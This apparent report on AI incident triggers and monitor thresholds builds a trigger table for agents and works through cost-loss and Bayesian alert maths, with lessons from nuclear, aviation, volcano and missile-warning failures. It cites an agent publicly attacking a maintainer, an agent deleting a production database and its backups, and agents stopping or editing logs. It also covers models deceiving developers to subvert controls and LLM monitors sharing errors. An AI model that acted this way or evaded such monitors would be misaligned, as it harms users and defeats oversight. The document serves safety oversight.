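| A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign, below the threshold for escalation |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
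| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

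The ricin case is the most instructive about working with poor information. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, so the incident failed at the first step. If investigators later found that a chatbot had helped to make the poison, the incident would escalate at once under the third criterion. "We don't know" had the same effect as "no", although the first criterion allows assessors to record their confidence. A scheme for use during an incident needs to treat the two answers differently, for instance by holding the case open at a raised level until someone knows.

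Some of the escalations also relied on judgement more than the table suggests. The Grok images and the psychological harm both fell short of Level 4 on the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. Both cases escalated because the assessors judged the combined harm to be more serious than the numerical descriptions allowed. In the spying case, the short version of the third criterion doesn't make it obvious which of its three conditions a campaign directed by people would meet.

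Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases can't represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might decide differently. They recommend exercises with several parties, which would show how often people disagree. All ten incidents were also already notable, and without a sample of ordinary events, the test can't measure how often the criteria would escalate something harmless.

### Where triggers lose incidents

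The faults in the results often began in the definitions that triggers depend on, or in the data behind those definitions. If a severity scale has no description for emotional dependence, assessors can't score an incident involving it, and without a score the incident can't cross a threshold, however well the trigger is worded.

Data can be missing for different reasons. A single developer may see too few cases to notice a pattern that would be clear if several developers pooled theirs. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors found the network of planted websites, which no amount of data from AI systems would have revealed. Developers usually see the first signs of an incident but have the least incentive to report them, so Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be compulsory.

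The paper identifies four patterns that lead to missed incidents, and three of them are clear in the wording of laws. The comparison below follows the paper's account of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on the most capable AI models) and the rules under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms.

| Law | Wording of the trigger | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A "serious incident", including serious harm to health or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | None in the definition |
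| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", including stolen model weights that lead to death, injury or property damage, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| DORA | A major disruption to a financial firm's computer systems, measured in several ways | More than 10% of users or 100,000 clients; more than 24 hours; two or more EU countries; more than €100,000 in costs |

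The first pattern is a trigger that requires harm to have occurred, even though the danger is visible earlier. SB 53's provision on stolen model weights, the files that make up a trained model, is an example. It applies only once the theft has led to harm, but the developer cannot see what a thief does with the weights. Nuclear plants, by contrast, declare a General Emergency when core damage is imminent, without waiting for a release. The World Health Organization's rules likewise require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

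Early triggers cause more false alarms, so they need some justification. Gomez and colleagues would use them where there is little time to intervene, where severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and where no one party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Of the provisions they examined in the two AI laws, they found that only SB 53's provision on deception works fully as an early trigger. However, that provision requires a judgement about whether the model was being deceptive. A responder can establish that an agent switched off a log much sooner than they can establish whether it was trying to deceive anybody.

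The second pattern is to judge every incident alone. SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding incidents together, whereas DORA requires financial firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. If a faulty update at the invented firm led forty agents to delete one configuration file each, no single agent's behavior would look alarming, but forty customers would be affected.

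A third pattern is thresholds that people cannot test in practice. To apply the AI Act's wording on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list the relevant duties, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's casualty and damage figures are precise, but so high that a wide range of harm falls below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but reaches neither figure.

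DORA's numerical thresholds are easier to use in the first hour. Suppose that at 09:00 one of the firm's agents deletes a table that a bank's payment app needs. By 09:30 the bank knows that 12% of the app's users, in Germany and Austria, can't pay. The incident has already passed two of DORA's thresholds, though the bank doesn't yet know its duration or cost. Nobody can yet say whether a missed payment has seriously harmed anyone, as the AI Act would require. But DORA's thresholds still measure consequences, so the bank learns of the deletion from its customers. The firm also needs triggers that can fire on the deletion itself.

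The fourth pattern is looking for separate events when the harm is continuous. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in a thousand, though it also found that the rate was rising. The two companies measure overlapping but different things, so their figures cannot be combined. Developers need to agree on categories and then measure the harm continuously before anyone can set a tolerance for it.

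### When the definition depends on the cause

On 16 October 2026, the US national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but may also apply to firms that deploy them. They use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to use it for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

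According to the National Law Review, a "control incident" occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. A near miss falls short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore don't count actions that result from prompt injections or backdoored models as control incidents, because they treat those actions as instructed. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. A backdoored model is one that someone has altered to misbehave on cue.

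An earlier CISA exercise defined incidents by their effects. SecurityWeek reported that the definition covered incidents that put an AI system or connected systems and data at risk, disrupted the system's behaviour and required someone to intervene. A responder could apply it without knowing who had told the AI system to do what.

The causes are still worth separating. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, argues that events that look alike may need different investigations. Suppose an agent working for one customer writes to another customer's server. If it followed a planted instruction, the firm has to find the document containing it and every other agent that read that document. If nobody instructed it, the firm has to check agents with the same model and similar tasks instead. A count that mixed hijacked agents with agents that exceeded their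 task unprompted would also be a poor guide to either problem. Attacks would still be handled if the causes were separated, because they already fall under ordinary cybersecurity rules. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar division in its general guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

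Two people at security companies have criticised the definition from the responder's side. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection and backdoored models a blind spot, and objects that the guidance is not addressed to the outside organisations that agents have broken into. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a sponsored article in which an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, makes a more practical objection. The expert says that investigators often do not know the agent's intent during an incident, but do have an account, its permissions and a log of actions. Both companies have products to sell, but the second objection holds regardless.

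Instruction is somewhat easier to establish than intent, because an instruction leaves a trace in what the agent read. An engineer can prove an injection by finding the planted text. Proving that an action was uninstructed is harder, because the engineer has to check everything the agent read, including web pages that may have changed since, and then rule out a backdoor in the model. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that conventional monitoring may not capture prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They added that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, so running the task again may not settle the question.

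Gomez and colleagues considered making intent a criterion but left it out, partly because it is "rarely determinable at triage", the first quick sorting of cases. They point out that under international health rules, countries must report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

This objection applies less to the agencies' guidance than its central definition suggests. The Vanguard USA reports that the guidance's shutdown practices cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or that someone has tampered with. An operator can respond to all of these before it knows whether the event was a control incident. It applies the definition later, when it investigates and reports.

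How an incident is classified can affect who finds out about it. According to a vendor's comment in Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, OpenAI first classed one incident as misalignment rather than a security matter, and the incident became known only when researchers published their findings.

The firm should therefore keep the cause out of its triggers and put it in the incident record. The entry can start as "unknown" and change to "operator", "adversary" or "uninstructed" when someone has evidence. While the cause is unknown, the engineer should act on both possibilities. In the example, that means restricting the agents that read the same documents as well as those that do the same work.

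### Rewriting "agent behaves unexpectedly"

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from five countries advised organisations to assume that AI agents "may behave unexpectedly", according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. This is sensible advice for planning, but it would be nearly useless as a trigger because experienced and new engineers expect different behaviour from agents. It also doesn't specify an indicator, value, duration or mode.

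To replace it, the firm first needs something to compare an agent's actions with, so an engineer writes a work order before each job. The order lists the systems the agent may change, the access keys it may open and the files it may delete. The firm also needs records that the agents cannot edit, such as those kept by the customers' servers and by the service that issues the keys. The firm can then write the trigger, which moves an agent to Restricted when these records show any one of the following.

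| Indicator | Value | Period | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to change a system that the work order does not list | 1 | Any | Live systems |
| Opening or use of an access key that the work order does not list | 1 | Any | Live and test systems |
| Attempt to delete a backup that the work order does not list | 1 | Any | Live systems |
| Deletion of other files that the work order does not list | More than 20, added up across agents with the same update | 10 minutes | Live systems |
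| Attempt by an agent to stop, edit or redirect a log | 1 | Any | Live and test systems |

The engineer on duty removes write access within five minutes of the record reaching the monitor, whatever the cause. Twenty files is a first guess, and the firm should revise it as it learns how many files its agents delete on an ordinary day.

The trigger gives clear answers for several events that would have started an argument under the old wording:

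- An agent deletes 2,000 files from a test copy that engineers discard every night. Nothing happens, because the files are not on a live system.
- An agent opens a key to a hospital's live database that its task does not require. It moves to Restricted, even if it never uses the key.
- An agent opens two hundred keys because the customer asked for new ones. Nothing happens, provided that the work order lists them.
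- An agent copies a customer's code to an outside server after reading a planted instruction. It moves to Restricted before anyone has found the instruction.
- Thirty agents stop sending logs because the logging service has crashed. This trigger cannot fire, since there is no record of anything. Silence needs a rule of its own.

PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, is a harder case. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent there ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The firm's trigger would fire on such an event, but a deletion may take seconds and five minutes could be too long, so the table refers to attempts. If the server holds any request to delete a backup until a person confirms it, the request can set off the trigger while the backup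 still exists.

The trigger also depends on how well the work order is written. An engineer in a hurry who writes "all systems" disables most of the trigger without changing the table. The firm can guard against this by having the monitor reject any work order that doesn't name individual systems.

The old phrase can stay in the scheme as a reason for moving an agent to Watch, since anyone on duty may raise the level on a hunch. NEI's guidance for nuclear plants similarly lets the emergency director declare an emergency on judgement when no instrument reading requires one.

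## Setting thresholds for noisy signals

The firm's trigger table relies on clear records, such as an attempt to edit a log. Much of what a monitor reports is less clear, because a program that looks for suspicious behaviour will sometimes flag harmless work and sometimes miss real damage. The firm therefore needs to decide in advance how probable an incident must be before it restricts or stops its agents, and then work out how probable an incident is when the monitor raises an alert. The figures below are invented, but weather forecasters have used the same method for about a century.

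### What an action costs and what it averts

The method is the cost-loss rule, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives for people deciding whether to protect themselves against bad weather. Protection costs C whatever happens, and bad weather costs an unprotected person L. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so protection is cheaper on average when p is greater than C ÷ L. If protection prevents only part of the damage, L is the part it prevents.

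An incident at the firm costs $2 million. Moving to Restricted costs $20,000 in delayed work and averts $1 million of the damage, so it is worth doing when the probability of an incident is above 2%. Moving from Restricted to Stopped costs a further $480,000 and averts the other $1 million, so it is worth doing when the probability is above 48%.

The threshold for stopping has to be based on how much more stopping costs than the cheaper option between stopping and doing nothing. Dividing the total cost of stopping, $500,000, by the $2 million it averts gives a threshold of 25%, but that only compares stopping with doing nothing. The table shows the average total cost of each choice.

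| Probability of an incident | No restriction | Restricted | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| 4.3% | $86,000 | $63,000 | $500,000 |
| 30% | $600,000 | $320,000 | $500,000 |
| 67% | $1,340,000 | $690,000 | $500,000 |

At 30%, stopping is better than doing nothing, but restricting is better still.

A threshold of 2% is ordinary in other fields. Richardson cites studies that put the ratio of cost to loss at 2–5% for orchard owners, 1–12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. Because these ratios differ, no single threshold suits everyone. The firm could reasonably restrict its agents sooner at a hospital than at a customer whose systems are easy to rebuild.

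The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, which is the wrong aim if one incident could bankrupt the firm. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example where a hazard occurs on one day in thirty and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when the warning system raised false alarms on 8% of quiet days, but minimising the worst monthly losses required false alarms on 23% of them. A firm that could not survive a $2 million loss should likewise set its thresholds lower and accept more false alarms.

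### What one alert is worth

Suppose that there is a 0.1% chance of an incident on any given day, or about one every three years. The monitor raises an alert on 90% of days with an incident and on 2% of days without one. It is tempting to conclude that an alert is probably real, but a count over 100,000 days shows otherwise:

- An incident occurs on 100 days, and the monitor raises an alert on 90 of them.
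- The other 99,900 days are quiet, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1,998 of them.

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts are real, or about 4.3%. This is Bayes' rule, which combines how common incidents are (the prior) with how the monitor behaves:

Probability of an incident after an alert = (0.001 × 0.90) ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

Since 4.3% is above 2% but far below 48%, one alert should move the firm to Restricted and no further. The firm can add this rule to its scheme as a trigger.

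Staff may find this rule hard to accept because they will see about 22 false alarms for every real one, but it still saves money on average. Over 1,000 days, about 20 false alarms cost $400,000, while a 90% chance of catching the one expected incident is worth $900,000 in averted damage.

All the rates must refer to the same unit, in this case the whole firm for one day. If the monitor instead raised a false alarm for 2% of agents each day, 400 agents would produce eight false alarms a day, and the calculation would no longer hold.

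Some monitors give a score instead of a simple alert, and a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of an incident. Richardson's rule needs probabilities that match how often incidents happen, and he notes that forecasters can usually correct biased probabilities by relabelling them. To do this, the firm would look up its past cases with scores near 0.8 and count how many were real incidents. If one in twenty were, it would treat a score of 0.8 as a 5% chance.

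Reducing false alarms is usually the best way to make alerts on rare events more informative. If the firm raised its monitor's detection rate from 90% to 99%, the probability that an alert is real would rise only from 4.3% to 4.7%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 8.3%. In Stephenson's equations, the average loss likewise depends more on the false-alarm rate and less on the detection rate as events become rarer.

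### When two monitors agree

Now suppose the firm adds a server monitor, which reads the records kept by customers' servers. It has the same error rates as the log monitor, and its mistakes are independent of the log monitor's, so a false alarm from one doesn't change the chance of a false alarm from the other. Of the 90 real alerts from the log monitor, the server monitor confirms 81. Of the 1,998 false ones, it confirms about 40. When both monitors raise an alert, the probability of an incident is 81 in 121, or about 67%, so the firm should stop its agents.

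The result is different if the second program also reads the agents' logs. Suppose it fires in 95% of the real cases that the log monitor catches, but also in half of the log monitor's false alarms, because the same odd-looking but harmless log entries set off both. Both then fire in 85.5 real cases and 999 false ones, so the probability that a double alert is real is about 7.9%. The firm should stay at Restricted, although the dashboard shows two alerts in either case. Two alerts would justify stopping only if the second program fired in no more than about 4.6% of the log monitor's false alarms.

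Shared mistakes are a problem for monitors built on language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges picking the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time on one test set. Yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The usual measure of this is the effective number of judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the effective number is about 1.4.

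Using models from different companies did not help much, because errors were about as strongly correlated between companies as they were among three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five weaker, openly available judges to six strong ones worked better, raising the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this more independent panel was less accurate. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

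*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The nine models were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99%. Cleverer ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

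Neither study tested models that watch agents, so the firm can't use these correlations. It can measure its own by running both programs on the same old records from days when nothing went wrong and counting how often they raise false alarms together. Until then, it should treat a second alert from a similar program as weak support for the first. Engineers face a similar problem with conventional software, and NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* gives reviewers guidance on assessing hidden defects that could make a nuclear plant's digital safety systems fail from a common cause.

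### Two votes out of three

Chemical plants and refineries often have several sensors vote on whether to shut down equipment. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a note from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, says that the voting rule should depend on how the equipment fails, the level of safety required, and the frequency and consequences of needless shutdowns. The table applies four common voting rules to the firm in the earlier example, assuming that each monitor has the same error rates as before and that all their mistakes are independent.

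| Rule | Incidents detected | Quiet days with a false alarm | Probability of an incident when the rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor fires | 90% | 2% | 4.3% |
| Either of two fires | 99% | 3.96% | 2.4% |
| Both of two fire | 81% | 0.04% | 67% |
| At least two of three fire | 97.2% | 0.12% | 45% |

Acting when at least two of three monitors raise an alarm is an attractive compromise. It detects more incidents than using one monitor and cuts false alarms from about seven a year to about one every two years. It also prevents a single broken monitor from triggering the action or blocking it.

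Yet the 45% probability of an incident falls just short of the threshold for stopping, because the rule treats two situations alike. If all three monitors fire, the probability is about 99%. If two fire and the third is working but does not, it is about 17%. The lower figure does not apply if the third monitor has crashed, since its silence is then not evidence against an incident. With these numbers, the firm should stop its agents when all three monitors fire and stay at Restricted when two fire and a working third does not.

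Voting also takes time, because the firm has to wait for a second alert. Suppose one monitor has fired and the firm can either restrict its agents at once, for $20,000, or wait to see whether another monitor also fires. If an incident would do no harm during the wait, waiting costs about $2,000 on average, because the firm will rarely need to restrict anything. If half of the preventable damage would occur during the wait, the average rises to about $23,000. The two choices cost the same when about 42% of the preventable damage would occur during the wait.

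An agent can delete a database in seconds, so the firm should remove the agents' write access after a single alert. Once that access is gone, the firm can wait for agreement between signals before stopping the agents.

### A lower threshold for coming down

The firm should return to normal work at a lower probability than the 2% at which it restricts the agents. Part of the $20,000 cost of restricting them is a one-off cost for interrupting jobs and telling customers. Suppose this is $12,000, and each day of restricted work costs $8,000. Once the firm has spent the $12,000, another day of restrictions costs only $8,000. If an incident could still do $1 million of avertable damage, that day is worth paying for as long as the probability is above 0.8%. The firm should therefore raise the level at 2% and lower it only at 0.8% or below.

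The gap also keeps the firm from repeatedly imposing and lifting restrictions. Suppose the estimated probability over five days is 2.3%, 1.7%, 2.2%, 1.6% and 2.1%. With a single threshold of 2%, the firm would restrict its agents three times and release them twice, at a cost of $60,000. With separate thresholds, it would restrict them once and keep them restricted for all five days. That would cost $52,000, and the agents would not have write access on the second and fourth days, when the danger had hardly changed.

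Japan's rules for the volcano Asamayama work similarly. Takagi and Yamasato, in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, explain that the Japan Meteorological Agency normally keeps the volcano at level 2 for about a month after the last sign that would justify raising it, to avoid frequent changes in a short time. In 2024 the agency added a trigger for eruptions that follow a partial blockage in the volcano. One of its conditions is that the recent rate of a certain type of small earthquake is at least 1.7 times the monthly average. If no eruption follows, the agency lowers the level about two weeks after it judges that the blockage has cleared, which requires the ratio to be back at 1 or below.

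Takagi and Yamasato applied the new rules to two eruptions in August 2019 that had come without a warning. The level would have risen 75 hours before the eruption on 7 August. The signs faded the next day and were too weak to trigger a new warning before the eruption on 25 August, but the month-long hold would have kept the level raised. The agency chose the trigger values by trial and error to fit these same eruptions, so this isn't an independent test. It does show how lowering the level slowly can cover a second event that the trigger would miss.

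### How often volcano alerts came in time

The calculations for the firm assume known error rates. The best record of real alert levels comes from volcanoes. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared the levels in force with the start dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They tracked the alert level from 30 days before each eruption until the eruption ended, and sorted the results into five patterns.

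| Pattern | What happened to the alert level | Share of eruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not rise before the eruption or during it | 39% |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption had begun | 39% |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 3% |
| Almost | It rose beforehand, but not to a high alert | 14% |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 5% |

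Winson and colleagues counted "almost" and "timely" as appropriate, so observatories gave an appropriate alert for only 19% of eruptions. In a sixth pattern, which made up a third of all alerts, the level rose and fell again without an eruption. Winson and colleagues counted these alerts as appropriate too, because the volcanoes had been restless, and on that basis 55% of alerts were appropriate. The 55% is a share of alerts rather than eruptions, so it leaves out every eruption for which nobody raised the level.

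The Japan Meteorological Agency raised the alert level too late when Mount Ontake in Japan erupted on 27 September 2014, after the period of the study. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, the volcano erupted at 11:52, and the agency raised the level from 1 to 3 at 12:36. The eruption killed 63 people. Takagi and Yamasato report that the agency had left the level at 1 because the warning signs were weaker than before the previous eruption, in 2007.

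Winson and colleagues give three explanations for the poor record. First, small eruptions often have few or no warning signs, and observatories missed 42% of the smaller eruptions, against 26% of those one size up. Second, many volcanoes have too few instruments. Alerts were appropriate 14% of the time where one or two seismometers were nearby, and 43% of the time where there were three or four along with other equipment. Third, scientists may hesitate to raise the alert level for fear of alarming the public or driving away tourists, though this is an inference because the data don't record motives.

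Alaska's record supports the first two explanations. Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018), in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, counted any formal warning before an eruption as a success. At volcanoes with a working local network of seismometers, the observatory warned of six of ten larger eruptions but only one of eleven small ones. Without such a network, it warned of two of 32 eruptions. Changing the threshold cannot help when the signal is absent or nobody is measuring it.

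Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise alert levels more freely, since missed and late alerts far outnumber premature ones. But this comparison understates false alarms. It counts an alert as premature only if the alert ended before an eruption that did come, and it counts an alert with no eruption as appropriate. A farmer who left home because of that alert would call it a false alarm. The advice may still be right, but it depends on how much harm each kind of alert causes, which Winson and colleagues invite countries to weigh for themselves.

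Japan's figures show the other side of the trade-off. Takagi and Yamasato examined 69 periods of unrest between December 2007 and March 2025. In 14 of them, an eruption followed a warning. Another 45 had a warning but no eruption, and 10 had an eruption without a prior warning. They divide the 14 by all 69 periods to get a score of 20%, which they call consistent with Winson and colleagues' 19%, but the two percentages measure different things. Japan gave warning in 14 of the 24 periods that included an eruption, or 58%, which is much better than 19%, but about three quarters of its warnings were false alarms.

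Japan's thresholds may still be high enough. About 24% of its warnings came before an eruption. Under the cost-loss rule, acting on such warnings is worthwhile if the action costs less than 24% of the harm it averts. Closing a path near a crater probably meets that test, but evacuating a town might not.

### If the numbers are guesses

The firm has very few incidents to count. If it had two $2 million incidents in its first year, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one incident every four years to seven a year. Its cost figures are also rough estimates. A critic could fairly say that the thresholds of 2% and 48% only make guesses look precise.

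A good way to answer this objection is to vary each guess tenfold and see which decisions change. In the table below, "two similar monitors" means the pair that shares half of its false alarms. An alert that doesn't justify restricting still moves the firm to Watch, because closer reading does little harm as long as reviewers have time for it.

| What changes | One alert | Two independent alerts | Alerts from two similar monitors |
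|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restricted | Stopped | Restricted |
| Incidents are ten times rarer | **Watch** | **Restricted** | **Watch** |
| Incidents are ten times more common | Restricted | Stopped | Restricted |
| An incident does a tenth of the damage | **Watch** | **Restricted** | **Watch** |
| An incident does ten times the damage | Restricted | Stopped | **Stopped** |
| Restricting costs a tenth as much | Restricted | Stopped | Restricted |
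| Restricting costs ten times as much | **Watch** | Stopped | **Watch** |
| Stopping costs a tenth as much more than restricting | Restricted | Stopped | **Stopped** |
| Stopping costs ten times as much more than restricting | Restricted | **Restricted** | Restricted |

Two conclusions hold in every row. One alert never justifies stopping, and two independent alerts always justify at least restricting. The firm can write both into its scheme without settling the argument about numbers. (If two guesses are badly wrong in the same direction, even these can fail.)

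The rule for one alert is less certain, but the firm can apply it without knowing the exact incident rate. One alert justifies restricting as long as incidents happen more often than about once every six years. The range estimated from two incidents in a year goes as low as one every four years, which is still often enough.

The decision to stop depends most on how much harm stopping would do, which the firm can partly control. If engineers build agents that can pause and resume without damaging a customer's data, stopping does less harm and the firm can set a lower threshold for it. Building such agents is probably easier than finding out the true rate of a rare event.

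The firm can learn the false-alarm rate fairly quickly because it has plenty of days without incidents. The detection rate is harder to know, since the 90% figure would have to come from staged tests, and a real incident may look nothing like them. One alert would still justify restricting if the monitor caught only 41% of incidents. But the other 59% would produce no alert, so changing the level at which the firm responds to alerts wouldn't help it catch them.

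## Choosing indicators that are hard to misread

A well-chosen threshold is no use if people misunderstand the reading they compare it with. Official inquiries have examined four cases of this in detail: a reactor accident, an airliner crash, a series of false missile warnings and an abandoned military rescue. All four operations had written rules and a misleading indicator.

### A light that showed a command

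At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a fault cut off the water supply to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water.

During the accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room led the operators to think that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it, according to the President's Commission on the accident. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, so its engineers knew about the hazard, but the light did not show whether the valve was closed.

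The plant also had a written trigger that should have alerted operators to the leak. If the pipe leading away from the relief valve was hotter than 130°F, they had to close a backup valve in the same line. But the relief valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the pipe was usually hotter than that, and the operators discounted the high readings.

Other instruments also pointed to a leak. BTW Media, a technology news site, lists falling pressure in the cooling system, rising radiation in the reactor building and a sump filling with water. The operators gave more weight to the rising water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. Steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank, so it looked as if the reactor had plenty of water. Their training had stressed that the tank must not fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The President's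 Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had never been specifically trained in the dangers of water reaching boiling point in the core.

The leak lasted about two hours and twenty-two minutes, until the operators closed the backup valve. Plant staff declared a site emergency shortly before 7 a.m., nearly three hours after the first fault, and a general emergency at 7:24. Both declarations followed radiation alarms, and by then the core was badly damaged. An indicator showing the valve's actual position could have revealed the leak within the first minute.

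The commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident agreed that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But the commission did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause, and it examined what had confused the operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to show the position of relief valves directly.

The firm with 400 agents could easily build an indicator that misleads in the same way. When an engineer moves an agent to Restricted, the console might show "write access removed" as soon as it sends the instruction, even though the agent may hold a login that a customer's server will accept for another hour. The console should attempt a harmless write with that login and show "write access removed" only after the server rejects the write.

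### A warning that stopped as the danger grew

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the pilots had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had a checklist for unreliable airspeed. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article on the official report, they recognised that they had lost airspeed data but did not carry out the checklist. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The Foundation reports that they either thought the warning was false or mistook the shaking of the aircraft for a sign that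 they were flying too fast.

Then the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Small vanes on the fuselage measured the angle at which the air met the wings, and the warning depended on that angle. Vanes are unreliable in a weak airflow, so the aircraft's computers rejected their readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The aircraft was falling with its nose so high that the probes measured a speed below that, so the computers had no valid angle and did not sound the warning.

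| What the aircraft is doing | Measured airspeed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flying normally | Above 60 knots | Silent |
| Stalled | Above 60 knots | Sounds |
| Stalled, with the probes badly out of line with the airflow | Below 60 knots | Silent |
| Still stalled, but with the nose coming down | Rises above 60 knots | Sounds again |

Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but on this flight doing so brought the stall warning back. A pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. It is hard to know how much this mattered, since the crew had not responded to the first 54 seconds of the warning either.

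Rejecting unreliable readings was reasonable. The flaw was that the stall warning stayed silent both when there was no valid reading and when there was no stall. Flying, an aviation magazine, reports that the investigators recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low airspeeds. One solution is a separate signal for "cannot tell". Another is to keep the alarm on until a valid reading shows that the danger has passed, though it may continue for a while after the aircraft has recovered.

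A log monitor that discards entries it cannot read can make a malfunctioning agent look safe. The agent may write thousands of garbled entries, and the monitor's count of suspicious actions would then fall to zero. The monitor should count the entries it discards, show the agent as "cannot assess", and keep earlier alerts open until it has readable records again.

### Test data in a live warning system

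False signals entered the American missile warning system several times in 1979 and 1980, but people stopped them before they did serious harm. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) analysed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts. If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a formal conference, which could escalate through three levels. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences at each level.

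| Conference | Purpose | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Deal with harmless detections and changes to the sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Bring in senior officers and take first steps to protect forces | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | Bring in all senior people, including the president | 0 | 0 |

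Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, and there had probably been four threat assessments. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists another on 6 June 1980, but a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that staff handled the alarm at a lower level.

In October 1979, a rocket body falling out of orbit caused one of the four threat assessments, and in March 1980, Soviet training launches caused another. The other two originated inside the warning system.

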